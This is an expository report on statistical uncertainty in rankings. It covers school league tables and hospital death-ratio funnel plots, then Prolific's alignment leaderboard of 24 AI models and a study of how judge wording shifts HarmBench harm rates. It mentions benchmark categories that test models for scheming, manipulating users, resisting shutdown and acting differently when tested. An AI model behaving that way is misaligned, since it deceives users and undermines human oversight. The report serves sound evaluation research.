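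A single number also can't describe a whole school, even after adjustment. Goldstein's 2014 review reports that across 66 inner London schools, the correlation between a school's effect in mathematics and its effect in English was only about 0.1.

### Whether to publish the tables

Foley and Goldstein reviewed the use of league tables in education and policing for the British Academy in *Measuring success* (2012). They found little good evidence about the tables' effects and recommended that every table carry a prominent "health warning". They also suggested that institutions could avoid some of the harm by using the tables internally to improve instead of publishing them.

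Part of that harm comes from what schools do to climb the ranking. *School League Tables* (Goldstein, 2013), a guide for head teachers based on the same review, describes schools that enter only certain pupils for certain exams or keep low achievers out of the results. Goldstein recommends warnings but concedes that readers often ignore them. Many readers never see them because, as Leckie and Goldstein point out, newspapers usually drop the confidence intervals and sort the schools by score.

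The best evidence for publishing league tables comes from Wales, which abolished them while England did not. *A natural experiment in school accountability*, by Burgess, Wilson and Worth, compared how results changed in the two countries over the same period. It found that schools in Wales became markedly less effective relative to those in England, except for the top quarter, which showed no effect. In the worst-performing quarter, pupils fell behind their English peers by three GCSE grades, according to Tes' *Abolishing league tables impacts results*. The findings helped to reverse the policy in 2011, according to the University of Bristol's *Raising school attainment and informing parent choice*.

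This is strong evidence that publishing league tables affects schools, but not that the tables rank schools accurately, since even a noisy ranking can embarrass a weak school into improving.

Researchers also dispute whether the tables help parents. Allen and Burgess concluded in a 2010 paper that parents who chose a school by its published exam results would, on average, get better results for their child than parents who chose at random. In *A response to Allen and Burgess*, Goldstein objected that the paper had no significance tests and that its conclusion was close to inevitable. Schools' average GCSE scores six years apart have a correlation of 0.7 to 0.8, so schools with high results usually still have them six years later. When they used value-added scores instead, Allen and Burgess found a much weaker benefit or none.

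Goldstein did not want to ban all tables. According to the 2014 review, public institutions have to be accountable and performance data can help, but readers are entitled to see the uncertainty. The review suggests websites that let parents pick a few schools and see each one's chance of being the best. That seems better than a general warning because the uncertainty is part of the answer, so a newspaper can't easily leave it out.

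### Equal and unequal numbers of scenarios

AI models usually take the same test, so their sampling variances are nearly equal. Shrinkage then reduces every gap by about the same proportion and hardly ever changes the order. Suppose the models' true pass rates have a standard deviation of 5 percentage points around an average of 70%. On a test of 100 independent scenarios, the true variance T is 25 and the sampling variance S is 21, which gives a reliability of 0.54. A model that scores 10 points above average is then estimated to be only 5.4 points above it, but its rank stays the same. With 900 scenarios, the estimate is 9.1 points.

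Nobody knows T in advance, but a simple estimate is the variance of the observed scores minus S. For the ten identical models, this estimate should be near zero, and shrinkage would then give all ten nearly the same score. But with so few models the estimate is rough, and it can easily be positive by chance even when the models don't differ. When all the models take the same test, S should exclude the noise they share.

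Shrinkage affects the order more when sample sizes differ, as they do in tables built from users' votes, such as Chatbot Arena. For example, a new model might win 60% of 200 votes and an established one 58% of 5,000, against equally strong opponents. If the average is 50% and true win rates have a standard deviation of 5 points, the new model's estimate shrinks to 56.8% and the established model's only to 57.8%, which puts the established model ahead.

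An AI model doesn't change with each year's intake as a school does, but predicting how it will behave poses a similar problem because its users may care about situations unlike those in the test. If the correlation between models' true scores on the test and in those situations were 0.64, as it was for schools five years apart, predictions would have a standard error equal to 77% of the real spread between models, even with unlimited test scenarios. Evaluators also disagree about whether to adjust alignment scores for a model's general capability, much as school scores can be adjusted for intake.

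## Hospital death rates: funnel plots instead of ranks

A national newspaper named the English hospitals with the highest and lowest death rates in the 2005/6 financial year. Tu and Gilthorpe (2007) responded with statistical theory and computer simulations in *The most dangerous hospital or the most dangerous equation?* Small hospitals tend to appear at both ends of such a list because chance affects their rates more. If every hospital had a true success rate of 65%, a hospital with 50 patients would have a 14% chance of scoring at least 10 percentage points above or below that rate, while for one with 900 patients the chance would be practically zero.

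Shrinkage pulls the small hospitals back towards the average, but the result is still a ranked list. David Spiegelhalter, who co-wrote the fertility clinic study, described a chart without ranks in a 2005 paper, *Funnel plots for comparing institutional performance*.

### Drawing the funnel

A funnel plot takes four steps:

1. Choose a benchmark rate, p0. It can be the average of all the hospitals or a target set in advance. Draw it as a horizontal line.
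2. Put the number of patients, n, on the horizontal axis and the success rate on the vertical axis.
3. For each n, draw inner limits at p0 ± 1.96 × √(p0(1 − p0)/n) and outer limits at p0 ± 3.09 × √(p0(1 − p0)/n).
4. Add each hospital as a dot.

A hospital whose true rate equals the benchmark has about a 5% chance of falling outside the inner limits and a 0.2% chance of falling outside the outer ones. With a benchmark of 65%, the limits are:

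| Patients | Inner limits (95%) | Outer limits (99.8%) |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 51.8–78.2% | 44.2–85.8% |
| 100 | 55.7–74.3% | 50.3–79.7% |
| 250 | 59.1–70.9% | 55.7–74.3% |
| 900 | 61.9–68.1% | 60.1–69.9% |

A score of 75% is unremarkable for a hospital with 50 patients, but it is outside the inner limits for one with 100 and outside both the inner and outer limits for one with 250.

A ranked list shows which hospital is first, while a funnel plot shows which hospitals, if any, differ from the rest by more than chance. Ten identical hospitals would all fall inside the plot's outer limits about 98% of the time.

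The inner limits produce false alarms when there are many hospitals. *Statistical methods for healthcare regulation* (Spiegelhalter, Sherlaw-Johnson and colleagues, 2012) plots the change in rates of MRSA, a drug-resistant infection, at 168 English hospital trusts (a trust runs one or more hospitals). Sixteen were outside the inner limits, but chance alone would put about eight there. HealthGrades, an American rating system, used even narrower 90% limits. Spiegelhalter and colleagues estimate that between a third and a half of the hospitals it singled out as unusually good or bad were false positives.

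Two hospitals inside the funnel can still differ. With 900 patients each, rates of 62% and 68% are both within the inner limits, but they are 2.7 standard errors apart. The plot compares each hospital with the benchmark, so a patient choosing between two hospitals needs a direct comparison of the two.

### A year of deaths in England

NHS England, which runs the country's health service, publishes a death ratio for each trust. The ratio is the number of patients who died in the hospital or within 30 days of leaving, divided by the number expected from national averages, given the patients' characteristics. A ratio of 1 means as many patients died as expected. The funnel plot of these ratios has expected deaths on its horizontal axis.

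NHS England's *Summary Hospital-level Mortality Indicator (SHMI)* (2026) covers 118 trusts and about 282,000 deaths between April 2025 and March 2026. Eleven trusts had more deaths than expected and eight had fewer. The other 99 were within the expected range, but a ranked list would still give each of them a different place.

NHS England's *About the Summary Hospital-level Mortality Indicator (SHMI)* says that ranking trusts by this ratio is inappropriate. Even without noise, ranks could mislead because each trust's expected deaths depend on its own mix of patients. A trust that mostly treats frail 85-year-olds and one that mostly treats younger patients could have the same ratio without being equally good for either group.

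But NHS England does rank trusts by other measures. In September 2025 it launched league tables that order trusts by average score on a set of performance measures, according to HTN's *Top performing trusts listed in newly launched NHS Oversight Framework league tables* (2025). The Health Foundation's *Snakes and ladders* (2026) criticizes key flaws in their design.

### More scatter than chance allows

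The average trust in the 2026 figures had about 2,400 deaths, so the sampling error of its ratio is about 2%. A trust of that size with 5% more deaths than expected would fall outside 95% limits based on sampling error alone. Statisticians call the data overdispersed when far more hospitals fall outside such limits than chance and a few unusual hospitals can explain.

Spiegelhalter and colleagues give four possible causes of the scatter. Very large samples can make unimportant differences statistically significant. A measure may depend more on hospital policy than on chance. The adjustment for differences between patients may be poor, or the quality of care may really vary. The scatter alone is not enough to identify the cause.

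To detect overdispersion, Spiegelhalter and colleagues first convert each hospital's result into a z-score, its distance from the benchmark in standard errors:

z = (hospital's result − benchmark)/s0

where s0 is the standard error for a hospital that exactly meets the benchmark. They then average the squared z-scores of all I hospitals:

φ = (z₁² + z₂² + … + z_I²)/I

If chance is the only source of scatter, φ should be close to 1. With 118 hospitals, it would exceed 1.22 only about one time in 20.

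A few very bad hospitals could raise φ so much that they would fall inside the corrected limits. To prevent this, Spiegelhalter and colleagues first pull in the extreme z-scores, a step called Winsorizing. For example, they replace each z-score in the top tenth with the value at the edge of that tenth, and do the same at the bottom.

One of the two ways to widen the limits is the multiplicative correction, which multiplies every standard error by √φ on the assumption that the usual formula understates the sampling error. *Outlier identification and monitoring of institutional or clinician performance* applies it to 41 hospitals with a φ of 4.39, which makes the limits 2.1 times as wide. This reduces the number of outliers from several to two, one worse than expected and one better.

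The additive correction assumes that hospitals have different true rates, which vary around the benchmark with a variance of τ². The limits become

benchmark ± k × √(s0² + τ²)

where k is 1.96 or 3.09. If the hospitals are all about the same size, τ² is roughly s0² × (φ − 1), the observed variance minus the sampling variance. More patients reduce s0 but not τ, so the funnel stops narrowing and its limits become almost parallel, as REF's *Methods for Comparing Clinical Outcomes across Institutions* describes. Spiegelhalter and colleagues generally recommend this version because it usually fits the data better.

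They drew both versions for emergency admissions at 168 trusts in the third quarter of 2006. The multiplicative correction doubled the standard errors. The additive one used a τ of 0.05 on a square-root scale, which is about 0.10 in the death ratio itself. These values give the following upper 99.8% limits for the ratio:

| Expected deaths | No correction | Multiplicative | Additive |
|---|---|---|---|
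| 100 | 1.33 | 1.71 | 1.48 |
| 300 | 1.19 | 1.39 | 1.39 |
| 600 | 1.13 | 1.27 | 1.36 |

The multiplicative correction sets wider limits than the additive one for small trusts and narrower limits for large trusts. Mid Staffordshire, a trust where investigators later found serious failures, was outside the limits with the additive correction but inside them with the multiplicative one.

### How a wide correction can excuse failure

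The additive limit in this example never falls below 1.33, however large the trust is. A very large trust could therefore have 30% more deaths than expected in a quarter without crossing it. That tolerance is fair if the extra scatter comes from patients' health, but if it comes from bad care, the correction treats bad care as normal.

Significance's *Stafford Hospital* reports that in one set of English death ratios, 34 trusts were above the uncorrected limits but only ten were above the wider, corrected ones. It says the health service probably wouldn't take a method seriously if it flagged more than a handful of trusts. But it adds that by using the wider limits, the service implicitly accepts that trusts perform differently even with similar patients.

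The best evidence that wide limits miss real differences comes from a Dutch study. In *Mortality differences between ICUs that are regarded as 'in control'*, Termorshuizen, Brinkman and colleagues (2026) studied 759,498 admissions to 88 intensive care units over 11 years. They counted each unit once for every year it took part, for a total of 877 results. Only 12 fell outside the widest limits, four above and eight below.

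Termorshuizen and colleagues then looked for differences among the results inside those limits. For two patients with the same risk in two randomly chosen units, they compared the odds of death in the worse unit with the odds in the better one. The median ratio was 1.20, so a patient with a 12% risk of death in the better unit would have a risk of about 14% in the worse one.

Even among results inside the narrower 95% limits, the median ratio was 1.13, which chance could not explain. Some units had high death rates year after year but always stayed within the widest limits. Termorshuizen and colleagues recommend following each unit over several years as well as checking the annual funnel plot. They did not investigate why the units differed, and they warn that even a persistently high death rate does not prove poor care.

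Limits labelled "95%" can also be too narrow to contain 95% of trusts. According to HSCIC's *Indicator Specification* (2015), the official English method discards the highest and lowest tenth of trusts before estimating the extra scatter. The remaining trusts vary less than the whole group. If all the trusts came from one bell curve and were about the same size, the method would capture only 44% of the variance, and about 20% of trusts would fall outside the "95%" limits.

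If NHS England still uses this method, it should expect to flag about 23 of 118 trusts even if there is no separate group of good or bad trusts. It flagged 19 in the 2026 figures, which is weak evidence that such a group exists. But five of the 11 trusts flagged as high and seven of the eight flagged as low had been outliers in the same direction a year earlier. Sampling luck does not carry over from one year's patients to the next, so much of the difference must be lasting, whether it comes from the care, the patients or the records.

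### Bad care or bad records?

Hospitals with high death ratios often blame their records. The expected number of deaths depends on the illnesses that staff record and clerks convert into codes. If the codes leave out illnesses other than the main one, patients look healthier than they are, so the expected number of deaths falls and the ratio rises even though the care is the same.

The Queen Elizabeth Hospital in King's Lynn made this argument in April 2026. About 1,600 of its patients had died, against 1,255 expected, according to QOSHE's *Norfolk hospital disputes data showing it is one of country's deadliest NHS* (2026). Rebecca Martin, the hospital's medical director, said a coding backlog had made patients seem less ill than they were.

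That defense has some support. In May 2026, NHS England named the hospital among 16 trusts with many invalid diagnosis codes and advised caution with their figures. But coding could explain the whole gap only if complete records raised the expected deaths by 345, or 27%. Chance is not a plausible explanation either, because the gap is almost ten standard errors.

The Care Quality Commission, which inspects English hospitals, found problems with the care itself. After an unannounced inspection, it downgraded the hospital's emergency and medical care and issued a warning (Rush, 2026, *QEH told to improve emergency and medical care*). That makes it harder to dismiss the death ratio as a clerical error, but it does not show how many of the extra deaths, if any, came from poor care. The hospital could have had both clerical errors and poor care.

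Mid Staffordshire shows the danger of accepting such explanations too quickly. According to Spiegelhalter and colleagues, two monitoring systems had been raising alerts about its death rates since mid-2007, and the trust repeatedly blamed coding. The regulator began an investigation in March 2008 and found that death rates had been too high for a sustained period, especially among emergency patients. It also found many organizational failures.

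Most alerts have less serious outcomes. In 2009–10, about 30% of the death-rate alerts that the regulator handled led a hospital to adopt an improvement plan. NHS England compares a high ratio to a smoke alarm because it is a reason to investigate before judging the hospital. More than half of the trusts that did badly when the current ratio was new blamed coding, according to HSJ's *Trusts blame high SHMIs on poor coding*. Because so many trusts gave this explanation, it needs to be checked against patients' records in each case.

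### Funnel plots for AI models

Most alignment leaderboards test every model on the same number of scenarios. All the dots then sit above one point on the horizontal axis, and the funnel becomes a flat band, as it would for the 24 models on Prolific's leaderboard. The band still shows which models differ from the average by more than sampling error, but it loses the funnel's main advantage of accounting for differences in sample size.

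Automated tests can also be so large that the band becomes too narrow to be useful. Suppose the models' true pass rates average 65%, with a standard deviation of 10 points. On a test of 100 scenarios, about 18% of the models would fall outside the 99.8% limits. With 900 scenarios the share would be 63%. With 10,000 it would be 88%, and the chart would show only that the models are not identical.

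Correcting for overdispersion would bring most of the models back inside the funnel, but the correction is harder to justify here than for hospitals, which treat different patients. The models all respond to the same scenarios, so most of the extra scatter comes from the models themselves or from a judge that favors some of them. An additive correction would treat real differences in behavior, which the leaderboard is meant to reveal, as background variation.

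The average is also a questionable standard for comparing AI models, because it depends on which models the publisher includes. Adding several old, weak models lowers it and makes every other model look better. A fixed target avoids this problem. If a model should pass 95% of scenarios and the test has 900, the lower 99.8% limit is 92.8%, regardless of which other models are tested.

Funnel plots are more useful for comparing categories of different sizes within one model's results. Suppose a model passes 65% of all its scenarios, but only 54% of 50 privacy scenarios and 57% of 250 honesty scenarios. A sorted list would show privacy as the model's worst category. On the funnel, the privacy score is inside its inner limits (51.8–78.2%), while the honesty score is below its inner limits (59.1–70.9%), so the evidence of a weakness is stronger for honesty.

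This comparison assumes that the two categories are equally hard. If they aren't, an evaluator can follow the hospital method by calculating each category's expected failures from other models' results, then plotting the ratio of actual to expected failures.

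## Prolific's alignment leaderboard: scenario sampling among 24 models

Petrova and Burden tested 24 models from nine companies on 37 behaviors in six categories for the ranking they published in February 2026. Of the 904 scenarios, 239 test manipulation of users, 217 honesty, 166 scheming (covertly working towards the model's own goals), 104 safety, 103 corrigibility (accepting human correction and shutdown) and 75 robustness to users who try to get the model to break its rules. Each behavior has about 24 scenarios on average.

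Some scenarios came from Bloom, a program that writes test scenarios from a description of a behavior. Others came from Petri, a tool that automatically probes models for worrying behavior, and people wrote the rest. Human reviewers checked every machine-written scenario. In a separate study, 100 participants with AI experience rated 100 of the scenarios for realism, with an average score of 4.1 out of 5.

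Petrova and Burden add new models to the live leaderboard as developers release them, so its ranking may differ from the paper's. In November 2026, Prolific still described the leaderboard as a test of 904 scenarios.

The calculations below are this report's, not Petrova and Burden's. They apply the tools from medicine and education to the pass rates in the February paper. They assume the judge's marks are correct, although Petrova and Burden compared those marks with marks from people and two other models.

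### How far apart the models are

The 24 pass rates average 64% and have a standard deviation of 13 points. For a model near the average, the standard error on 904 independent scenarios is √(0.64 × 0.36/904), or 1.6 points. The variance of the observed scores is therefore about 178 and the sampling variance about 2.5, which gives a reliability of

(178 − 2.5)/178 = 0.99

Almost all of the spread is real, if the scenarios are independent.

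Because reliability is this high, shrinkage barely changes the scores. First-place Claude 4.5 Sonnet moves from 90.0% to 89.7%, and last-place Mistral Large 3 moves from 42.8% to 43.1%.

The flat funnel band for 904 scenarios has inner limits of 61.1% and 67.4% and outer limits of 59.3% and 69.2%. Six models are above the outer limits and nine are below them. The other nine, from GPT-OSS 120B in seventh place to Gemini 2.5 Flash in 15th, are within the outer limits, so the chart does not distinguish them from an average model.

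### Comparing two models scenario by scenario

Twenty-four models form 276 pairs. If all the models were equally good, about 14 of those pairs would differ significantly at the 5% level by chance. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (Mandujano Reyes, 2026) simulates a smaller case, with four equally good models and 400 shared questions. Without a correction for multiple comparisons, at least one of the six pairs differed significantly in 19% of the simulations.

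Petrova and Burden used the Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% error allowance by the number of comparisons. The difference between two models is then significant only if its p-value is below 0.05/276, or 0.00018, which requires a gap of 3.74 standard errors instead of 1.96. They report that 216 of the 276 pairs (78%) met this threshold.

Their paper does not name the test, but Prolific's *Alignment Leaderboard* describes paired tests, which compare two models on each scenario they share. Take GPT-5.2, which ranks third with 787 passes, and Claude 4 Sonnet, which ranks fourth with 722. Suppose GPT-5.2 passed 97 scenarios that Claude 4 Sonnet failed, and failed 32 that Claude 4 Sonnet passed. (The split is invented, but it fits the published lead of 65.) The scenarios that both passed or both failed add nothing to the gap. If b and c are the two kinds of disagreement, the standard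 error of the lead, counted in scenarios, is

√(b + c − (b − c)²/n) = √(129 − 65²/904) = 11.2

so the lead is 5.8 standard errors. If the two models had taken separate tests, the standard error would have been 15.7 scenarios and the same lead only 4.1 standard errors.

Miller's formula for the gap between two models on a shared test gives the general gain from pairing. If each model's score has variance s² on a single scenario and the two scores have correlation r, their difference has variance 2s²(1 − r), compared with 2s² on separate tests. Pairing therefore multiplies the standard error of the gap by √(1 − r). When r is 0.5, as in the invented split, the standard error falls by 29%, the same reduction as from doubling the number of scenarios.

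The techniques are old, but in 2024 Miller argued for using them in language-model testing. Prolific says research from Anthropic, where Miller works, inspired its methods. Miller calls the gain from pairing "free" because it needs no extra testing.

Pairing does not always change the conclusions. Mandujano Reyes compared six small models, which scored from 23.8% to 29.1% on 1,497 questions from MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning. Pairing cut the standard error of a difference to 1.28 points, which implies an r of a little under 0.4. But five of the 15 pairs of models differed significantly with or without pairing, and correcting for multiple comparisons left three. One of those three was so close to the significance threshold that a second, equally reasonable method found no significant difference.

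Petrova and Burden do not publish r for their models. Unpaired tests on their pass rates with the Bonferroni correction separate about 187 pairs (68%), and paired tests assuming an r of 0.5 separate about 207 (75%). The second figure is closer to their 216, which suggests they did use paired tests. They may also have tested the scores from 1 to 5, which contain more detail than a pass or a fail.

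The paper does not mention running any scenario more than once. Using single runs would not invalidate the standard errors for predicting how a model would do on new scenarios, because the variation between scenarios already includes the randomness in the model's responses.

### Why 78% of pairs differ but few neighbors do

Only two of the 23 pairs of neighbors in the ranking are distinguishable after the correction: third and fourth place (7.2 points apart) and fifth and sixth (8.3 points apart). Paired and unpaired tests both give this result. Without the correction, paired tests would distinguish six pairs.

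This is compatible with the 78% because neighbors are the closest pairs in the table and make up only 8% of all pairs. With an r of 0.5, a pair in the middle of the table needs a gap of about 6 points to pass the corrected test. The average gap is 2.1 points between neighbors and 15.2 points between two models picked at random.

If the 24 models were evenly spaced over the same 47 points and any gap of at least 6 points counted as significant, only models at least three places apart would be distinguishable. That would include 231 of the 276 pairs, or 84%, but no neighboring pairs.

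A high percentage of distinguishable pairs mostly reflects how widely the models' scores are spread. It is little help in judging whether the seventh model is better than the tenth, and Petrova and Burden acknowledge that neighboring models are often within measurement uncertainty of each other. For example, Grok 4.1, Kimi K2 and DeepSeek V3.2, ranked eighth to tenth, passed 603, 602 and 596 scenarios.

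The top two, which are one scenario apart, are even harder to separate. If r is 0.5, they disagreed on about 81 scenarios, which makes the standard error of that lead nine scenarios. Miller gives a formula for the number of scenarios needed to detect a true gap of a given size. For an 80% chance of detecting a gap δ in one planned comparison, it amounts to

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (variance of the difference on one scenario)/δ²

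If the true gap between the two Claude models is the observed 0.11 points, detecting it would take about 575,000 scenarios, so it is sensible to treat them as equal. For two models near the middle of the table, 904 scenarios are enough to detect a gap of about 4.5 points.

### Scenarios that share a behavior

All of these figures treat the 904 scenarios as independent, but the scenarios fall into 37 groups by behavior. Scenarios for one behavior test the same weakness, and many may come from the same written description. GPT-4o averages 3.69 out of 5 across the whole test but only 1.67 on privacy protection. Once it has failed several privacy scenarios, another failure is not very surprising, so each new privacy scenario adds less information than an unrelated one would.

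To see how much this matters, take a group of m scenarios whose scores each have variance s² and whose pairs all have correlation ρ. The variance of their sum contains m variances and m(m − 1) covariances of ρs² each. Dividing by m² gives the variance of the group's average:

(s²/m) × (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

The first factor is the usual formula and the second is the penalty for clustering. If the groups are independent of one another and about the same size, the same penalty applies to the whole test. With 24.4 scenarios per behavior and a ρ of 0.2, the penalty is 1 + 23.4 × 0.2, or 5.7. This multiplies the standard error by the square root of 5.7, or 2.4, raising it from 1.6 points to 3.8. The 904 scenarios then provide only as much information as 159 independent ones.

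A correlation of 0.2 is an assumption, since Petrova and Burden do not publish the real figure. Miller measured the effect on three tests of reading and mathematics, using Anthropic's models. Working backwards through the formula gives a rough correlation for each:

| Test | Questions per group | Growth in standard error | Implied correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| DROP (questions about the same passage) | 16.4 | 3.05 times | 0.5 |
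| MGSM (translations of the same problem) | 10 | 1.88 times | 0.3 |
| RACE-H (questions about the same passage) | 3.3 | 1.10 times | 0.1 |

Scenarios that share only a behavior are probably less alike than translations of one mathematics problem, so a correlation of 0.5 would be surprising here. But the correlation is unlikely to be near zero, because some behaviors are much harder than others. Across the 24 models, the average score is 2.56 on privacy protection and 4.83 on evaluation awareness (behaving properly when the model knows it is being tested). Petrova and Burden list averages for the six hardest and four easiest behaviors. If single scores vary as much across the full test as they did in the check on the judge, those ten behaviors alone would produce a correlation of roughly 0.1. The other 27 behaviors and each model's particular weaknesses would add to it.

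A ranking depends on the gaps between models' scores, and clustering affects those gaps differently from the scores themselves. If privacy scenarios are equally hard for two models, they lower both scores equally and the gap stays the same. The gap changes when one model has a weakness that the other lacks. Claude 4.5 Sonnet scored a perfect 5.00 on privacy protection and beat GPT-4o there by 3.3 points, compared with about 1 point on the whole test. A test with twice as many privacy scenarios would have put the two models further apart.

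Miller's method handles this by calculating the difference between the models on each scenario and then clustering the differences. The statistical model that Mandujano Reyes recommends is less suitable because it gives each group of questions a single effect that all the AI models share, and a shared effect cancels out when two AI models' scores are subtracted. The statistical model would need another term for each combination of AI model and behavior to capture GPT-4o's trouble with privacy.

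If the differences also have a correlation of 0.2 within behaviors, the corrected tests separate only about 46% of all pairs, and none of the 23 pairs of models with adjacent ranks. The published figure is much higher, at 78%, so Petrova and Burden's test probably did not account for clustering. Prolific calculates clustered intervals for individual scores but shows them only when a reader hovers over the ± value. It would be more useful to show them by default.

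### Rank intervals for four models

The table below gives 95% rank intervals for four models, using Holm's method as for the fertility clinics. The 95% level applies to each model's interval separately. The paired columns assume an r of 0.5, and the last column also assumes a correlation of 0.2 within behaviors.

| Rank | Model | Pass rate | Unpaired | Paired | Paired and clustered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
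| 1 | Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 90.0% | 1–3 | 1–2 | 1–3 |
| 3 | GPT-5.2 | 87.1% | 1–3 | 1–3 | 1–3 |
| 10 | DeepSeek V3.2 | 65.9% | 6–15 | 7–14 | 6–18 |
| 24 | Mistral Large 3 | 42.8% | 23–24 | 23–24 | 20–24 |

The top three models are close together and fourth place is 7 points behind them, so even the clustered intervals keep GPT-5.2 in the top three. It is less clear whether GPT-5.2 could be first, because its paired interval includes first place but Claude 4.5 Sonnet's rules out third, the same mismatch as between clinics A and B. Requiring the paired intervals to hold for all 24 models at once widens Claude 4.5 Sonnet's to 1–3 and DeepSeek V3.2's to 6–15.

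DeepSeek V3.2 is typical of models in the middle of the ranking. Its pass rate is within 5 points of nine other models', and when clustering is accounted for, it could hold any of 13 places. A buyer could reasonably use this ranking to choose GPT-5.2 over DeepSeek V3.2, but not to choose between DeepSeek V3.2 and Kimi K2, which is one place higher.

The same standard errors allow a rough forecast of a second test. Both tests would contain noise, so the chance that two models keep their order depends on the observed gap divided by √2 times its standard error. For the top two, the chance of a reversal is about 47%. Across all 23 neighboring pairs, we would expect about six reversals with 904 fresh scenarios on the same behaviors, and about eight if the behaviors were also new, assuming a correlation of 0.2. The two sets of scores would still correlate at about 0.99 in the first case and 0.92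 in the second, so the two tables would look very similar overall.

### Are the 37 behaviors a sample?

Clustered standard errors treat the 37 behaviors as a sample from a larger set that the test could have covered. If readers care about exactly these 37, chance affects only which scenarios represent each behavior, so variation between behaviors no longer adds to the error. With a correlation of 0.2, the standard error of a score becomes 1.6 × √0.8, or 1.4 points, slightly less than the ordinary formula gives.

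The same pass rate therefore has a standard error of 1.4 points as a measure of these 37 behaviors and 3.8 points as a measure of behavior in general. More testing on the same behaviors would not close that gap.

The same distinction applies to single questions. NIST's *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* shows that models' confidence intervals on GPQA-Diamond, a set of hard science questions, are wider when the score is meant to cover all similar questions, not just those in the test.

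There is a reasonable case for treating the list as complete, because Petrova and Burden did not pick the behaviors at random. They chose ones that matter for users' safety, using records of real incidents, experience from deliberate attacks on models, and theories about how AI systems might go wrong. A company concerned about the same 37 behaviors can use the smaller error.

But the table is called an alignment leaderboard, and most readers will take it as a ranking of alignment. Petrova and Burden encourage that reading when they suggest that a model's overall score might predict its behavior in untested areas, since scores on most behaviors rise and fall together. The larger error, 3.8 points, is the one that applies to such a prediction. Even that is only a rough guide, because the formula assumes a random sample of behaviors, and a hand-picked list could be unrepresentative in ways no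 formula can detect.

If we treat the list as complete, we also have to decide how much each behavior should count. The overall pass rate weights every scenario equally, so manipulation counts for 26% of the result and robustness for 8%. Counting the six categories equally would about double the weight of robustness, which is the weakest category for 14 of the 24 models, including the top three. Petrova and Burden plan to add scenarios where models remain weak, which would lower pass rates even if no model changed and could reorder the top models.

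### Rankings on a single behavior

The live leaderboard also lets readers sort the models by a single behavior. Each behavior has only about 24 scenarios, so sampling error is much larger than in the overall ranking, and the usual formula for it starts to fail. In *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) warn that error bars based on the central limit theorem (the result that averages of large samples roughly follow a bell curve) are usually far too narrow on small tests. They recommend other methods for tests with fewer than a few hundred items.

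Suppose a model passes 22 of 24 scenarios. The usual 95% interval for its pass rate runs from 81% to 103%, but a pass rate can't exceed 100%. An exact interval, calculated from the probability of each possible number of passes, runs from 73% to 99%. If the model passes all 24, the usual formula gives a standard error of zero, as if the model could never fail, while the exact interval runs from 86% to 100%. Perfect scores do occur, such as Claude 4.5 Sonnet's on privacy protection.

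Prolific aims for 32 scenarios per behavior, to have an 80% chance of detecting a medium-sized difference (half a standard deviation) between two models. Miller's formula, (1.96 + 0.84)²/0.5², gives 31.4, which rounds up to the same number. With the current average of 24 scenarios, the chance is about 70%.

That target is suitable for comparing two particular models on one behavior. A full ranking involves 276 pairs of models, and correcting for that many comparisons lowers the chance of detecting the same difference with 24 scenarios to about 10%. Restoring it to 80% would take about 85 scenarios per behavior, or more than 3,000 in total.

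Scores on some behaviors can still separate models because the differences are very large. Average scores on privacy protection range from 1.22 to 5.00. On evaluation awareness they range only from 4.40 to 5.00, so ranking 24 models on it would mean very little.

### Guidance for evaluators

Evaluators no longer need to write their own statistical code for any of this. *evalci* (2026) describes a software library that uses decades-old methods for paired tests, clustered errors and corrections for multiple comparisons. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) applies clustering to reworded questions. It estimates error by resampling whole questions with all their rewordings, because several versions of one question are not independent evidence.

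A few benchmarks now also include tests of their own precision. *MÖVE* (Dalerci, Michael and colleagues, 2026) ranked 39 models for use in German public administration and tested how much the results depended on the sample, the judge and the prompt wording.

Official guidance covers less of the problem. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* describes a draft that the US standards agency published in January 2026 and opened for comment until the end of March. The draft has a section on analyzing and reporting results. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose members include the United States, the United Kingdom, Japan and the European Union, published *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* in 2026. It tells evaluators to use varied test items and to check whether they have enough to detect the differences they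 care about.

But the network's document covers neither the interpretation of results nor tests of how likely a model is to behave in a certain way, and an alignment leaderboard depends on both. The work on schools and hospitals is more useful to a publisher deciding whether to treat 37 behaviors as a sample, or whether to print ranks at all.

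## HarmBench under twelve judge instructions: how the judge moves the ranking

The rank intervals for Prolific's leaderboard assume that the judge marks every response correctly. A different judge, or the same judge with a reworded instruction, might mark the same responses differently. *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?* (Zhang, 2026) measured the size of this effect on HarmBench, a public set of 400 harmful requests on subjects such as cybercrime, chemical weapons and copyright.

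Zhang collected one response to each request from six target models. One judge model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, labeled every response as harmful or not harmful 12 times, with a different instruction each time. All 12 instructions defined harm as specific, actionable information that enables the behavior in the request. Zhang told the judge in six of them to break the response into claims and check each one ("atomic"), and in the other six to assess the response as a whole ("holistic"). Half the instructions in each group gave the judge an expert persona, and the other half were neutral. Zhang wrote three wordings, meant to be equivalent, for each of these four combinations.

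DeepSeek V3's harmful-response rate ranged from 13.3% to 37.5% across the twelve judge instructions, a swing of 24.2 percentage points. Rewording alone, within one combination, produced up to 20.1 points of movement. Switching between atomic and holistic instructions changed the average rate by only about 3 points.

The third wording was the strictest in all four combinations. Zhang suggests that its persona, a "seasoned content safety specialist", may have made the judge stricter than a "senior AI safety evaluator" did. But the third neutral wordings had no persona and were about as strict, so the persona can't be the whole explanation.

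Most of the movement came from the 100 copyright requests, where the harmful rate moved by 39.6 points between instructions. No other category moved by more than 5.4 points, and the judge never found a harmful response in the harassment category. Copyright makes up a quarter of the test, so it accounts for roughly 10 of the 12 points by which the average of the six models moved. Zhang thinks copyright moved so much because people can reasonably disagree about whether, for example, a paraphrase of a copyrighted text is harmful. A publisher could remove much of the instability by settling such cases in the instruction or by reporting copyright separately.

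### How often the order changed

The ranking was much more stable than the rates. Zhang measured agreement between rankings with Kendall's tau, the share of model pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. It is 1 for identical rankings and −1 for opposite ones. Across all pairs of instructions, the mean was 0.89 (95% interval 0.80–0.96). Six models form 15 pairs, so the rankings from two instructions differed on fewer than one pair on average.

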